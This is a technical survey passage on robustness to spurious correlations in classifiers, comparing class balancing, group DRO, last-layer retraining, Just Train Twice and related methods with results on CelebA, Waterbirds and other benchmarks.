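Class balancing needs no gender labels on the training images, and class reweighting did fairly well in the table above. But it doesn't remove the correlation between gender and blond hair. In CelebA, the odds of being blond are about 15 times higher for women than for men. Giving all blond people 5.7 times the weight multiplies the odds for both genders by 5.7, so the odds for women are still about 15 times higher. However, the odds for men rise from 1:48 to about 1:8, so a model should be less likely to answer "not blond" for a man whose hair is hard to make out.

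LaBonte and colleagues tested class balancing without careful tuning. They fine-tuned pretrained networks with standard settings and no early stopping, and on CelebA they trained for about three times as many steps as usual. They tried class subsampling and two forms of class reweighting, upsampling and upweighting (multiplying the smaller class's loss). On CelebA and CivilComments, the datasets with the most unequal classes, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training under both forms of reweighting and ended no higher than without balancing.

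The researchers attribute the collapse to overfitting on the minority group within the smaller class. If each epoch of upsampling draws as many images as CelebA's training set contains, a network trains on each image of a blond man about 67 times in 20 epochs, and on each image of a non-blond person about 12 times. This repetition gives it many chances to memorise the 1,387 images of blond men. Early stopping seems to prevent the collapse, which would explain why class reweighting reached 82.9% when Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tuned it.

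Class subsampling avoids repeating examples, but its effect depends on which groups lose examples. It keeps every example in the smaller class and removes, on average, the same fraction of each group in the larger class.

| Group | All training data | After class subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 22,880 | 22,880 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 1,387 |
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 12,550 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 11,717 |
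| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1,057 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 56 |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1,057 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 56 |

In CelebA, the only rare group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class. Subsampling keeps all of them and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. LaBonte and colleagues found that it worked best of their class-balancing methods on this dataset, with a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%. In Waterbirds, the larger class contains a minority group, landbirds on water. Subsampling deletes about 128 of the group's 184 pictures, and worst-group accuracy fell.

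Youbi Idrissi and colleagues had advised against class subsampling altogether. In their tuned comparison, it made no difference on CelebA and lowered worst-group accuracy on the other three datasets. The group counts explain the loss on Waterbirds but not the one on CivilComments, where accuracy fell from 61.3% to 51.2%. Class subsampling leaves about 11,600 to 19,000 comments in each of that dataset's four main groups, so no group becomes rare. The advantage on CelebA may also depend on a weak baseline, since 74.1% is lower than Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' result for tuned standard training, though they used a different network.

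LaBonte and colleagues proposed a compromise called *mixture balancing*. It deletes examples from the larger class until the ratio between the classes reaches a chosen value, such as 2 to 1, and then upsamples the smaller class to make up the remaining difference. At 2 to 1, about 111 landbirds on water remain in Waterbirds, compared with 56 after subsampling alone, and training uses each waterbird twice as often as each landbird, compared with 3.3 times as often with upsampling alone. This ratio gave 81.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 79.9% for upsampling alone. On CivilComments, a 3 to 1 mixture was the best method, at 77.6%. On CelebA, mixture balancing reduced the collapse but didn't beat plain subsampling.

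Both steps are necessary. The results were worse when the researchers kept the whole dataset and only sampled the classes in a 2 to 1 ratio, because the classes remained unequal in training.

The ratio also has to be tuned, but this may not require group labels. On all three datasets, LaBonte and colleagues selected the same method and ratio whether they used the accuracy of the worst *class* or the worst group. This is more encouraging than the large losses that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found without group labels, but the task was easier because LaBonte and colleagues were choosing among a few forms of balancing with the other settings fixed. They also compared worst-class accuracy rather than average accuracy.

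Which class-balancing method a developer uses may also matter less if they later retrain the network's final layer. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, report that this retraining can raise worst-group accuracy to that of the best class-balanced model, even if the developer first trained the network with a worse balancing method.

### Adding rare examples

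Developers can also balance a dataset by obtaining more examples of the rare groups. The cats-and-dogs experiment by Chatterji and colleagues suggested that rare examples are the most useful to add. They are also usually the hardest to find, so it would help to know how many a dataset needs.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, studied this with a model in which the core and spurious features both follow bell curves. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ measure how clearly each feature separates its two values. A linear classifier gives the spurious feature a weight $\tau$ relative to the core one and has an offset $b$ towards one class. With $y$ and $a$ again coded as $+1$ or $-1$, its accuracy on a group is

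$$\mathrm{Acc}_{y,a} = \Phi\left(\frac{m_1 + \tau\, y a\, m_2 + y b}{\sqrt{m_1 + \tau^2 m_2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts a position on the bell curve into a proportion. The mix of groups in the training data determines $\tau$ and $b$. In a fully balanced dataset both are zero, and every group has the same accuracy, $\Phi(\sqrt{m_1})$.

The equations for $\tau$ and $b$ also give zero for some unbalanced mixes, provided the two classes are the same size and contain the attribute in the same proportion, whatever that proportion is. In CelebA, this would allow 1,387 men and 22,880 women in each class, for a total of 48,534 pictures, compared with 5,548 under full group balancing. However, the model assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out memorisation, which is the main danger when a group has only 1,387 pictures.

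Pan and colleagues tested 343 mixes on each of four datasets and found many unbalanced ones that did about as well as the balanced one. They also used the model to find which change in the mix would raise the mean accuracy over the groups fastest, and compared this route with moving straight towards balance, adding the same number of examples either way. On a small version of CelebA that grew from 2,000 to 5,000 images, worst-group accuracy from three starting mixes was as follows.

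| Starting mix | Towards balance | Following the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.3% | 80.2% |
| 2 | 51.8% | 64.0% |
| 3 | 75.5% | 76.9% |

The model's route also gave higher worst-group accuracy in all nine comparisons on the other datasets. But the researchers chose starting mixes for which the model predicted a large difference between the routes, with only 6% to 14% of the data in the smaller class. The benefit would probably be smaller on a typical dataset.

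Another of their experiments used a 9,000-image version of Waterbirds in which the rarest group had 28 pictures and worst-group accuracy was 37.6%. Copying examples until every group had 6,404 barely changed accuracy, which went to 36.6%. When the researchers used the model to guide the copying, they increased the 28 pictures only to 857, and accuracy rose to 54.1%. The resulting dataset had roughly 6,000 images of each kind of bird on one background and 830 of each on the other, so the two classes were nearly equal in size and had nearly the same proportion of backgrounds. The paper also reports results for deleting examples, but at least one figure must be wrong, because the worst-group accuracy (83.7%) is higher than the mean over the groups (77.7%).

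Image generators can add new pictures to the training data instead of copies. In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) did this without using gender labels. They clustered similar training images within each class, assuming that a shortcut such as gender would shape the clusters. Next, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to produce pictures for each cluster. They generated as many images as the original training set contained, mostly for the rarer clusters, and trained a ResNet-50 on both sets together. Finally, they refitted its last layer on a small generated set with equal numbers from each group of similar clusters.

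On CelebA, the full method reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.7%, compared with 44.6% for the standard-training baseline, while average accuracy fell from 95.5% to 90.1%. The extra training images contributed little of the gain. Without the last step, worst-group accuracy was 49.8%, meaning the model classified about nine more blond men correctly than the baseline did. The same number of images generated from a generic prompt gave 44.1%. By contrast, refitting only the last layer of an ordinary network on 564 generated images raised worst-group accuracy to 82.6%.

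The generated training images may have helped so little partly because rare clusters aren't necessarily made up of blond men. A cluster can be rare because of an unusual pose or lighting, and generating more pictures of that kind doesn't correct the gender imbalance. The generated images also didn't balance the training set, so the shortcut may have stayed useful.

In one test by Luo and colleagues, the small generated set did better than a real one. Refitting the last layer on 728 real validation images, with equal numbers from the four groups, gave only 62.8%. But they used a single random selection of those images and left out the usual penalty on large weights. The usual version averages over several selections, and the same paper lists it at 88.3%, above the full method with generated images. Unlike the generated set, however, it requires gender labels on the validation images.

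## Group DRO and last-layer retraining

Group balancing fixes each group's influence before training, using only the group sizes. Group DRO adjusts that influence during training, giving more weight to the groups on which the model does badly. Last-layer retraining leaves the main training run unchanged and uses balanced data only to retrain the network's final linear layer.

### How group DRO works

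In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to minimise the average loss of the worst group:

$$\min_w\ \max_g\ \hat{R}_g(w)$$

The name comes from an equivalent way of writing the objective. If group $g$ makes up a share $q_g$ of the cases, the least favourable mix for any model consists entirely of its worst group, so

$$\max_g \hat{R}_g(w) = \max_q \sum_g q_g\,\hat{R}_g(w)$$

where the shares can't be negative and must add up to 1. Minimising the worst group's loss therefore prepares the model for every possible mix, or distribution, of the groups.

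The training algorithm treats the shares as weights and updates them along with the model. Each step works as follows:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal probability for each, and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss $\ell$ on the example and multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the group weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
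4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the model's parameters, scaled by the group's new weight.

In practice the algorithm uses batches of examples, so one step can change several group weights. This example uses a batch that contains all four CelebA groups, with equal starting weights of 0.25 and a deliberately large step size of 0.5. The last column is for a second round, assuming the losses stay the same.

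| Group | Loss | Multiplier | Weight after one round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond men | 0.02 | 1.010 | 0.187 | 0.126 |
| Non-blond women | 0.10 | 1.051 | 0.195 | 0.136 |
| Blond women | 0.40 | 1.221 | 0.226 | 0.184 |
| Blond men | 1.50 | 2.117 | 0.392 | 0.553 |

After one round, the blond men have about twice the weight of either non-blond group. In real training, their loss would then start to fall. Each round multiplies the ratio between two groups' weights by $e^{\eta(\ell_g - \ell_h)}$, so the ratio stops changing once the two losses are equal. Reweighting by group size doesn't depend on the losses, so a rare group keeps a large weight even if its loss is low.

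An earlier algorithm for the same objective trained on whichever group was currently worst, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. The gradual updates avoid this instability and add less than 5% to the running time. For convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima), they proved that the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. This guarantee doesn't cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex.

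With convex losses, training with some set of fixed group weights would give the same model as group DRO, although finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. Without convexity, there may be no such weights. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two training points, where one model has a loss of at most 0.6 on both. Training with any fixed weights instead gives a model that does very well on one point and has a loss of 1.0 on the other.

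### Why it needs regularisation

Once a network fits every training example, the loss is close to zero in every group. The worst group's loss is then close to zero too, as is the average loss, so the group DRO objective is nearly the same for all such networks. The group weights also barely change, because the multipliers that update them are all close to 1.

Sagawa and colleagues found this on CelebA, where a ResNet-50 trained with group DRO and the usual settings classified practically every training image correctly but had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%, the same as under standard training. They describe the Waterbirds results as similar, but worst-group accuracy there was 76.9% with group DRO and 60.0% with standard training. Networks that fit the training data perfectly can still differ on new images, and the early group weights may have steered training towards a better one.

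Group DRO worked much better when a stronger L2 penalty or early stopping kept the network from fitting every training example. On CelebA, raising the penalty from 0.0001 to 0.1 brought worst-group accuracy to 86.7%, and stopping after one pass through the data brought it to 88.3%. Average accuracy fell from 94.7% to 93.5% with the stronger penalty and to 91.8% with early stopping. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% with an even stronger penalty and to 86.0% with early stopping.

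Regularisation alone doesn't improve accuracy on blond men, since the same penalty slightly lowered it under standard training. With group DRO, the regularised network correctly classified 93.4% of the blond men in the training set. Most of that accuracy carried over to new photographs because the network could no longer easily memorise the training examples.

However, the strength of the penalty has to be chosen carefully. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) report that group DRO failed altogether on CelebA when they raised the penalty to 1, the value Sagawa and colleagues had used on Waterbirds.

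Even with a strong penalty, small groups lose more accuracy between training and testing than large ones. On Waterbirds the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an allowance to each group's training loss:

$$\min_w\ \max_g\ \left\{\hat{R}_g(w) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

Here $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. At $C = 2$, the best value on Waterbirds, the allowance is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The smallest group then counts as the worst until its training loss is about 0.23 below the largest group's. In standard training the same term would have no effect, because it would only add a constant to the average loss.

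The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy by about three points. At $C = 4$ it overcorrected, and accuracy on the larger groups fell. On CelebA it raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points, which amounts to classifying about two more of the test set's 180 blond men correctly.

Group DRO also tolerates some error in the choice of groups. In one CelebA experiment, researchers replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, making 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, about eight points lower than with the true gender labels.

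### Correcting a network after training

Group DRO changes how the whole network trains. Menon and colleagues asked whether that was necessary, or whether the bias was mostly in the final layer. A network like ResNet-50 turns an image into 2,048 numbers, its learned features, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of them. If the features describe hair accurately but the last layer weights gender too heavily, it should be possible to correct the bias without changing the rest of the network.

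They tested two corrections on networks that had gone through standard training. One was to freeze the features and fit a new last layer, for example on a subsampled dataset. The other was to keep the network as it was and change its decision threshold. Where the network normally answers "blond" if its score $f(x)$ is above zero, the corrected rule is

$$\text{answer "blond" if } f(x) > t_{a(x)}$$

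with a separate threshold $t$ for each value of the attribute $a$, chosen on a validation set.

Ideally, a network's score would be a well-calibrated log-odds that included the 15-fold difference between women's and men's odds of being blond as a fixed shift. The threshold for men would then have to be $\ln 15 \approx 2.7$ lower than for women to cancel that shift. Real networks that fit their training data are usually overconfident, which is one reason to set the thresholds on held-out images.

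Menon and colleagues' slides show a consistent shift in the groups' scores, and both corrections were competitive with methods that change the training. With a correction, larger models could also have lower worst-group error than smaller ones. This is the opposite of what Sagawa and colleagues found for large reweighted networks in 2020, and it suggests that larger networks can learn better features even when their final answers for rare groups get worse.

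The threshold method is awkward because it needs each person's gender to make a prediction. It also openly applies different standards to men and women. A new last layer needs gender labels only while the developer is fitting it.

### Deep Feature Reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, developed the first of these corrections into a method called Deep Feature Reweighting. The main change was to fit the new layer on images that the network had not seen in training. The procedure is

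1. Train the network on all the training data in the standard way, with no group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and compute the features of a held-out set with group labels, usually the validation set.
3. Keep every held-out example of the smallest group and a random selection of the same size from each other group.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the features of these examples, with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights.
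5. Repeat the last two steps with ten random selections and average the resulting weights.

The L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which is useful because the balanced sets are small. On Waterbirds, the new layer takes 2,048 features but is trained on only about 500 examples. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was five points lower on Waterbirds and two points lower on CelebA. Averaging over three selections instead of using one raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from about 85% to 88.6%.

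The full method gave these results, which Kirichenko and colleagues set beside published figures for group DRO.

| | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, retrained last layer | Worst group, group DRO | Average, standard training | Average, retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
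| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Retraining the last layer matched group DRO on three datasets and fell three points short on MultiNLI. It takes minutes once the features are available, and the only setting to tune is the strength of the penalty. It depends less on how well the first training run went. A Waterbirds network trained with one set of choices had a worst-group accuracy of 24.1%, and retraining its last layer raised this to 88.0%.

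The comparison slightly favours last-layer retraining, because it trains on validation images that group DRO uses only for choosing settings. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that anyone who has group labels for those images should train on them. That is sensible advice for a developer, but it doesn't make the comparison equal.

### Whether the network had learned the core feature

A new last layer can only recombine existing features, so its success implies that the network already represented birds and hair fairly well. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this directly by varying how often the background matched the bird when training Waterbirds networks, then testing the networks on pictures of birds against plain grey.

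| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst group, normal images | Worst group, background removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

When the images had no background, the network trained with a 95% correlation between bird type and background recognised birds almost as well as the one trained on balanced data. This was true even of the network trained without any mismatched backgrounds.

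The network's scores help to explain why. The score for a full image was close to the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone:

$$f(\text{image}) \approx f(\text{bird}) + f(\text{background})$$

When a photo shows a waterbird in a forest, the bird raises the network's score for "waterbird" and the forest raises its score for "landbird". The network misclassifies the photo when the forest has the larger effect. If separate features produce the two effects, retraining the last layer can reduce the forest's effect while keeping the bird's.

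The researchers also reversed the task, so that the network had to recognise the background, with the bird as the spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on normal images and 93.1% when they removed the birds. Networks therefore used birds as a shortcut to backgrounds about as readily as they used backgrounds as a shortcut to birds, which is hard to explain if backgrounds are the easier feature.

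The bird features could also have come from earlier training, because all these networks started from one already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the contributions by retraining the last layer of networks with different training histories.

| Training before the new last layer | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
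| ImageNet, then the task | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The task only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

The grey-background test on Waterbirds is weak evidence that standard training on a biased dataset teaches a network to recognise birds, because the ImageNet features were nearly sufficient by themselves. The dataset's 4,795 images may be too few to teach a network this. CelebA is better evidence that a network can learn the intended features from biased data. A network trained only on its biased hair-colour data had a worst-group accuracy of 39.8%, and retraining only the last layer raised this to 85.0%, so the original training must have produced usable hair features.

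### Stacked images

Further experiments trained networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, the spurious attribute. The bottom half determined the label and showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The top digit agreed with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on each version and then fitted a logistic regression to its features using a balanced set. If this regression predicted the label well, the features had to contain information about the bottom half. At 95% and 99%, the regression was nearly as accurate as a network trained on the bottom halves alone, for all three kinds of image.

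At 100% correlation, the original networks had a worst-group accuracy of zero. The regression still recovered the digits and the clothes from the networks' features, but it failed on cars and trucks. This agrees with the earlier result of Shah and colleagues, who had studied only perfect correlations. If the shortcut always holds in training and the core feature is much more complex, the network may not learn the core feature well enough for last-layer retraining to work.

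The result for clothes at 100% is also less impressive than it looks. As a control, the researchers trained networks on the top digits alone, without the bottom halves, and fitted the same regression to their features. The regression reached 92.1% on clothes and 61.4% on vehicles, about the same as for the networks trained on the full images with a perfect correlation. Features learned for telling 0 from 1 are apparently good enough to tell coats from dresses. The full images produced clearly better features than the control only for the 7s and 9s, with 99% accuracy compared with 92.5%.

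### The need for unseen, balanced data

Fitting the new last layer on a balanced selection of the training images gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.7% on CelebA, compared with 88.3% when the layer was fitted on held-out images. Memorisation probably explains the difference. If the network has learned features specific to individual training photographs of blond men, a new layer can use them to classify those photographs correctly without relying more on hair.

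An experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues supports this. They left all 1,387 photographs of blond men out of the network's training and used them only to fit the last layer. Worst-group accuracy was still 89.0%. This suggests that the rare photographs are more useful for correcting the last layer than for training the rest of the network.

Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger gap with a related method. They trained a network on 70% of the CelebA training images in the standard way, then fitted its last layer on the other 30% with group DRO. Worst-group accuracy was 90.6%, compared with 69.2% when they fitted the last layer on images already used to train the network.

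Retraining on unseen data helps much less when that data is as unbalanced as the training set. Hill and colleagues considered whether held-out features lead gradient descent to a last layer that ignores the shortcut, but concluded that the method works mostly because the held-out set has better group balance. Both balance and unseen data seem to matter, since the 80.7% on CelebA came from balanced images that the network had already seen.

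Developers need to label the attribute and find enough rare cases, but this can take only a modest amount of work. Nguyen and colleagues still reached 87.3% on CelebA with group labels for only 5% of the validation images, or about 1,000 photographs. A sample of that size would include around nine blond men, and the method needed extra tuning to work with it.

### What remains of the shortcut

High worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that a network has stopped using the spurious attribute. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested Deep Feature Reweighting on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in their data had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, while none of the malignant ones did, so a network could learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is benign. To create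 the missing group, the researchers pasted patches into some malignant images in the validation and test sets.

| | Standard training | Retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that accuracy on the group that was initially worst rose from 64.4% to 85.8%. But retraining also lowered accuracy on benign lesions without a patch by almost 17 points, making them the new worst group. Worst-group accuracy, usually defined as the lowest accuracy of any group, therefore rose only from 64.4% to 77.7%. In a clinic, this would mean fewer missed cancers but more false alarms for healthy people.

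The researchers also looked at which features the new layer used. The L1 penalty had set 96% of the weights to zero, including those on features that responded mainly to patches. Some features with large weights responded only to the lesion, but others responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. A last layer can only scale such a mixed feature as a whole. It could cancel the patch's contribution by subtracting another feature that responds to patches, but the L1 penalty increases the loss for each extra feature used.

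These observations come from a few example images and from activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a feature. Le and colleagues warn that such maps may be inaccurate. Their accuracy figures also give reason to doubt that the original network treated patches as a sign of a benign lesion. If it had, it should have done worse on malignant lesions with a patch, but it did equally well with and without one. Accuracy was low on both groups, perhaps because only 12% of the training images were malignant. After retraining, the network was more accurate on malignant lesions with a patch than on those without. Every malignant image with a patch was artificial, so the new layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

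Kirichenko and colleagues' own work on texture provides clearer evidence that last-layer retraining has limits. When images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, an ordinary ImageNet network classified them by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

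### How much weight to give rare examples

Deep Feature Reweighting balances its small dataset by deleting examples. For large networks, this worked better than reweighting the examples, but a last layer has far fewer parameters. If there are fewer features than training examples, the layer usually can't fit all the examples, so the example weights continue to affect the result.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out the best weight for this case. They assumed two classes that form round, bell-shaped clouds of points, and a last layer trained with squared error. Let $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ be the shares of the rare and common class, $d$ the number of features, $n$ the number of examples and $\delta = d/n$. The two classes have the same error if each rare example has a weight of

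$$\tilde\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}$$

relative to a common one. The first term is the usual weight, the ratio of the class sizes. With $n_+$ rare and $n_-$ common examples, the whole formula simplifies to

$$\tilde\rho = \frac{n_- - d/2}{n_+ - d/2}$$

so the best weight is the ratio of the class sizes after subtracting half the number of features from each. With 800 common examples, 200 rare ones and 200 features, it is $700/100 = 7$ instead of the usual 4. The formula requires $n_+$ to be greater than $d/2$. Below that, no weight can make the two errors equal, and the best choice is to make the weight as large as possible.

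For this example, with class centres four standard deviations apart, the paper's equations give the following errors on the worse of the two classes:

- no correction, 9.4%
- deleting common examples, 9.1%
- the usual weight of 4, 5.65%
- the adjusted weight of 7, 5.5%

Weighting works better than deletion here because deletion leaves only 400 examples to estimate 200 coefficients. The adjustment itself adds very little, although Stromberg and colleagues call the improvement at these settings strong.

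The formula should matter more with very little data. The researchers tested it on recognising straight hair, which appears in 21% of CelebA images. Almost all the variation in the network's features lay along three directions, so they used $d = 3$ instead of the full number of features. With 20 images, the formula gives a weight of 5.3 instead of the usual 3.76, and the larger weight achieved much better accuracy on the worse class. With 1,000 images, the formula gives 3.78, almost the same as the usual weight, and neither weight was the best.

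The formula covers unequal classes, with no spurious attribute. For groups, Nguyen and colleagues compared reweighting, subsampling and group DRO for fitting the last layer on the same features and the same unseen images. Reweighting and subsampling had similar worst-group accuracy on CelebA (85.0% and 86.1%), but reweighting was better on Waterbirds (87.1% and 81.1%). Group DRO did better than both, with 90.4% on CelebA and 90.2% on Waterbirds. When they applied group DRO to the whole network, using the same 30% of the images, it reached only 78.3% on CelebA and 79.8% on Waterbirds.

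## Balancing when the attribute is not labelled

Group balancing and group DRO need a group label on every training example, and last-layer retraining needs one on every example in its balanced set. CelebA includes a gender annotation for each photograph, but most datasets have no such labels. One reason is cost, since labelling CivilComments requires annotators to check about 270,000 training comments for mentions of eight identities. Another is privacy, because people may not want a developer to record their gender, religion or health.

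Sometimes the developer doesn't know which attribute to label. Delzer and Bender discovered this by accident after building a small version of CelebA with gender as the shortcut. They used a tool that sorts images by which parts the network responded to, and it grouped the faces by background colour, which nobody had labelled. On tissue images from two hospitals, the tool picked out another unlabelled attribute, a black bar that happened to appear in only one class.

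Several methods therefore use a network's behaviour on the training examples to guess which ones are in the minority groups, then give those examples more weight.

### Just Train Twice

The best-known of these methods comes from *Just Train Twice* and has four steps:

1. Train a network in the standard way for a small number of epochs, $T$.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong. These form the error set $E$.
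3. Build a new training set that contains each example in $E$ $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$ times and every other example once.
4. Train a second network on this set in the standard way.

The second network therefore minimises

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{up}} \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(w; (x,y)) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(w; (x,y))$$

The first network has to stop training early, because a large network trained to the end makes no errors on its training data. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when $T$ was between 40 and 60 epochs and less well outside that range.

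The original worst-group results were good on all four datasets.

| | Standard training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

Without any group labels on the training data, the method closed an average of 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO. Average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.6% to 88.0%.

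Just Train Twice lost most of its advantage over standard training in the comparison by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues. It reached 75.6% on CelebA, while tuned standard training reached 79.7%, a difference that could be chance. The comparison put Just Train Twice at a slight disadvantage, because both methods were tuned with the same number of random combinations even though it had six settings and standard training had four. Even so, class reweighting did slightly better than Just Train Twice on average, and it doesn't require training a first network.

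Much of what the method does on CelebA is class balancing, which helps to explain why class reweighting is such a close competitor. The error set contained 94.7% of the blond men, but they made up only 9.4% of the set. That implies a set of about 14,000 pictures, and roughly three quarters of them showed blond women. Repeating every picture in the set 20 times raises blond men from 0.9% of the training set to about 6%, and blond people as a whole from 15% to about 59%.

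Two experiments on Waterbirds suggest that the mix of groups in the error set matters more than the particular examples. When the researchers replaced each example with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy hardly changed (from 86.7% to 86.0%). When they removed all the waterbirds on water, which follow the shortcut, from the set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%.

### Whether early errors mark the minority

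The method assumes that a briefly trained network follows the shortcut, so that its mistakes are mostly minority examples. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, worked out how well this should go. Suppose the attribute matches the label in a share $\rho$ of the training examples, and the network answers according to the attribute except with a small probability $\epsilon$. It then gets a minority example wrong with probability $1-\epsilon$ and a majority example wrong with probability $\epsilon$. By Bayes' rule, the minority's share of the errors is

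$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.95$, as in Waterbirds, and $\epsilon = 0.02$, this is 72%, or 14 times the minority's share of the data. If the network follows the shortcut less closely, the figure drops to 50% at $\epsilon = 0.05$ and 32% at $\epsilon = 0.1$.

The two minority groups made up about 46% of the actual Waterbirds error set in *Just Train Twice*, and more than half of the errors were waterbirds on water. The formula treats the two classes alike, but only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, and networks tend to misclassify a rare class early in training. The formula doesn't really apply to CelebA, because gender alone predicts hair colour poorly.

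The assumption also fails if the minority examples are easy to learn, since the first network will then get them right. Wrong labels are probably a bigger practical problem. When an example is mislabelled, a network that hasn't yet memorised its data will usually predict a different label, so the example goes into the error set. If 10% of CelebA's training labels were wrong, about 16,000 pictures would be mislabelled, compared with 1,387 pictures of blond men. The second network would then train repeatedly on wrong labels.

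Jo and colleagues measured this kind of damage, although not for Just Train Twice itself, by flipping 30% of the CelebA training labels at random. Worst-group accuracy fell from 80.9% to 58.8% for a method that refits the last layer with more weight on high-loss examples. It fell from 89.3% to 54.8% for Group DRO, which was given the true groups but also puts more weight where losses are high.

### Groups as branches of the network

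Garg and colleagues also infer groups from the network's errors, but they build these groups into the network. They first train it on the ordinary classes. They then give it two outputs for each class, an "easy" one for the training examples it classified correctly and a "hard" one for those it got wrong. In the hair-colour task, this makes four outputs, such as "blond, easy" and "blond, hard". They train the network again to predict these finer labels, and can repeat the process once more. For a new picture, the highest output gives the predicted class and the "easy" or "hard" label.

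The branches matched the real groups fairly well. The "blond, hard" output captured 73.3% of the blond men, and the corresponding output for landbirds captured 82.2% of those on water. These figures don't show what share of each branch belonged to the intended group. CelebA has about 16 times as many blond women as blond men, so if just 5% of the blond women went to the hard branch, they would outnumber the men there.

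Worst-group accuracy was 86.1% on CelebA and 88.0% on Waterbirds, slightly above the published results for Just Train Twice. Average accuracy on CelebA was 88.4%, about seven points below standard training. The results on the other three datasets were less convincing. On skin lesions, the method scored 0.959 on a measure of ranking quality, compared with 0.957 for standard training. On one set of altered digits, it did no better than standard training (93.7% compared with 93.9%). On a set with misleading colours, however, it raised worst-group accuracy from zero to 72.9%.

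Unlike Just Train Twice, this method needs no group labels for validation. The researchers sorted the validation images by the branch the network assigned them to, computed the accuracy in each branch, and used the lowest value to choose the settings and the number of rounds. They report that this value closely tracked true worst-group accuracy on their benchmarks. It isn't obvious that it always would, because all the images in a branch have the same predicted class, so a blond man misclassified as "not blond" counts as one error among thousands of people who really aren't blond.

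### Blurring the images

Early errors are available only if someone saves the network early in training. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) proposed a signal that can be measured after training has finished. It is based on the memorisation account, in which a network classifies most images by a shared rule and memorises the exceptions individually, so its answers on the exceptions should be more fragile.

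Kumar blurred every Waterbirds training image and flagged those whose predicted class changed. This flagged about 70% of the images in each minority group, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images, giving four inferred groups, and trained a new network by sampling equally often from each group.

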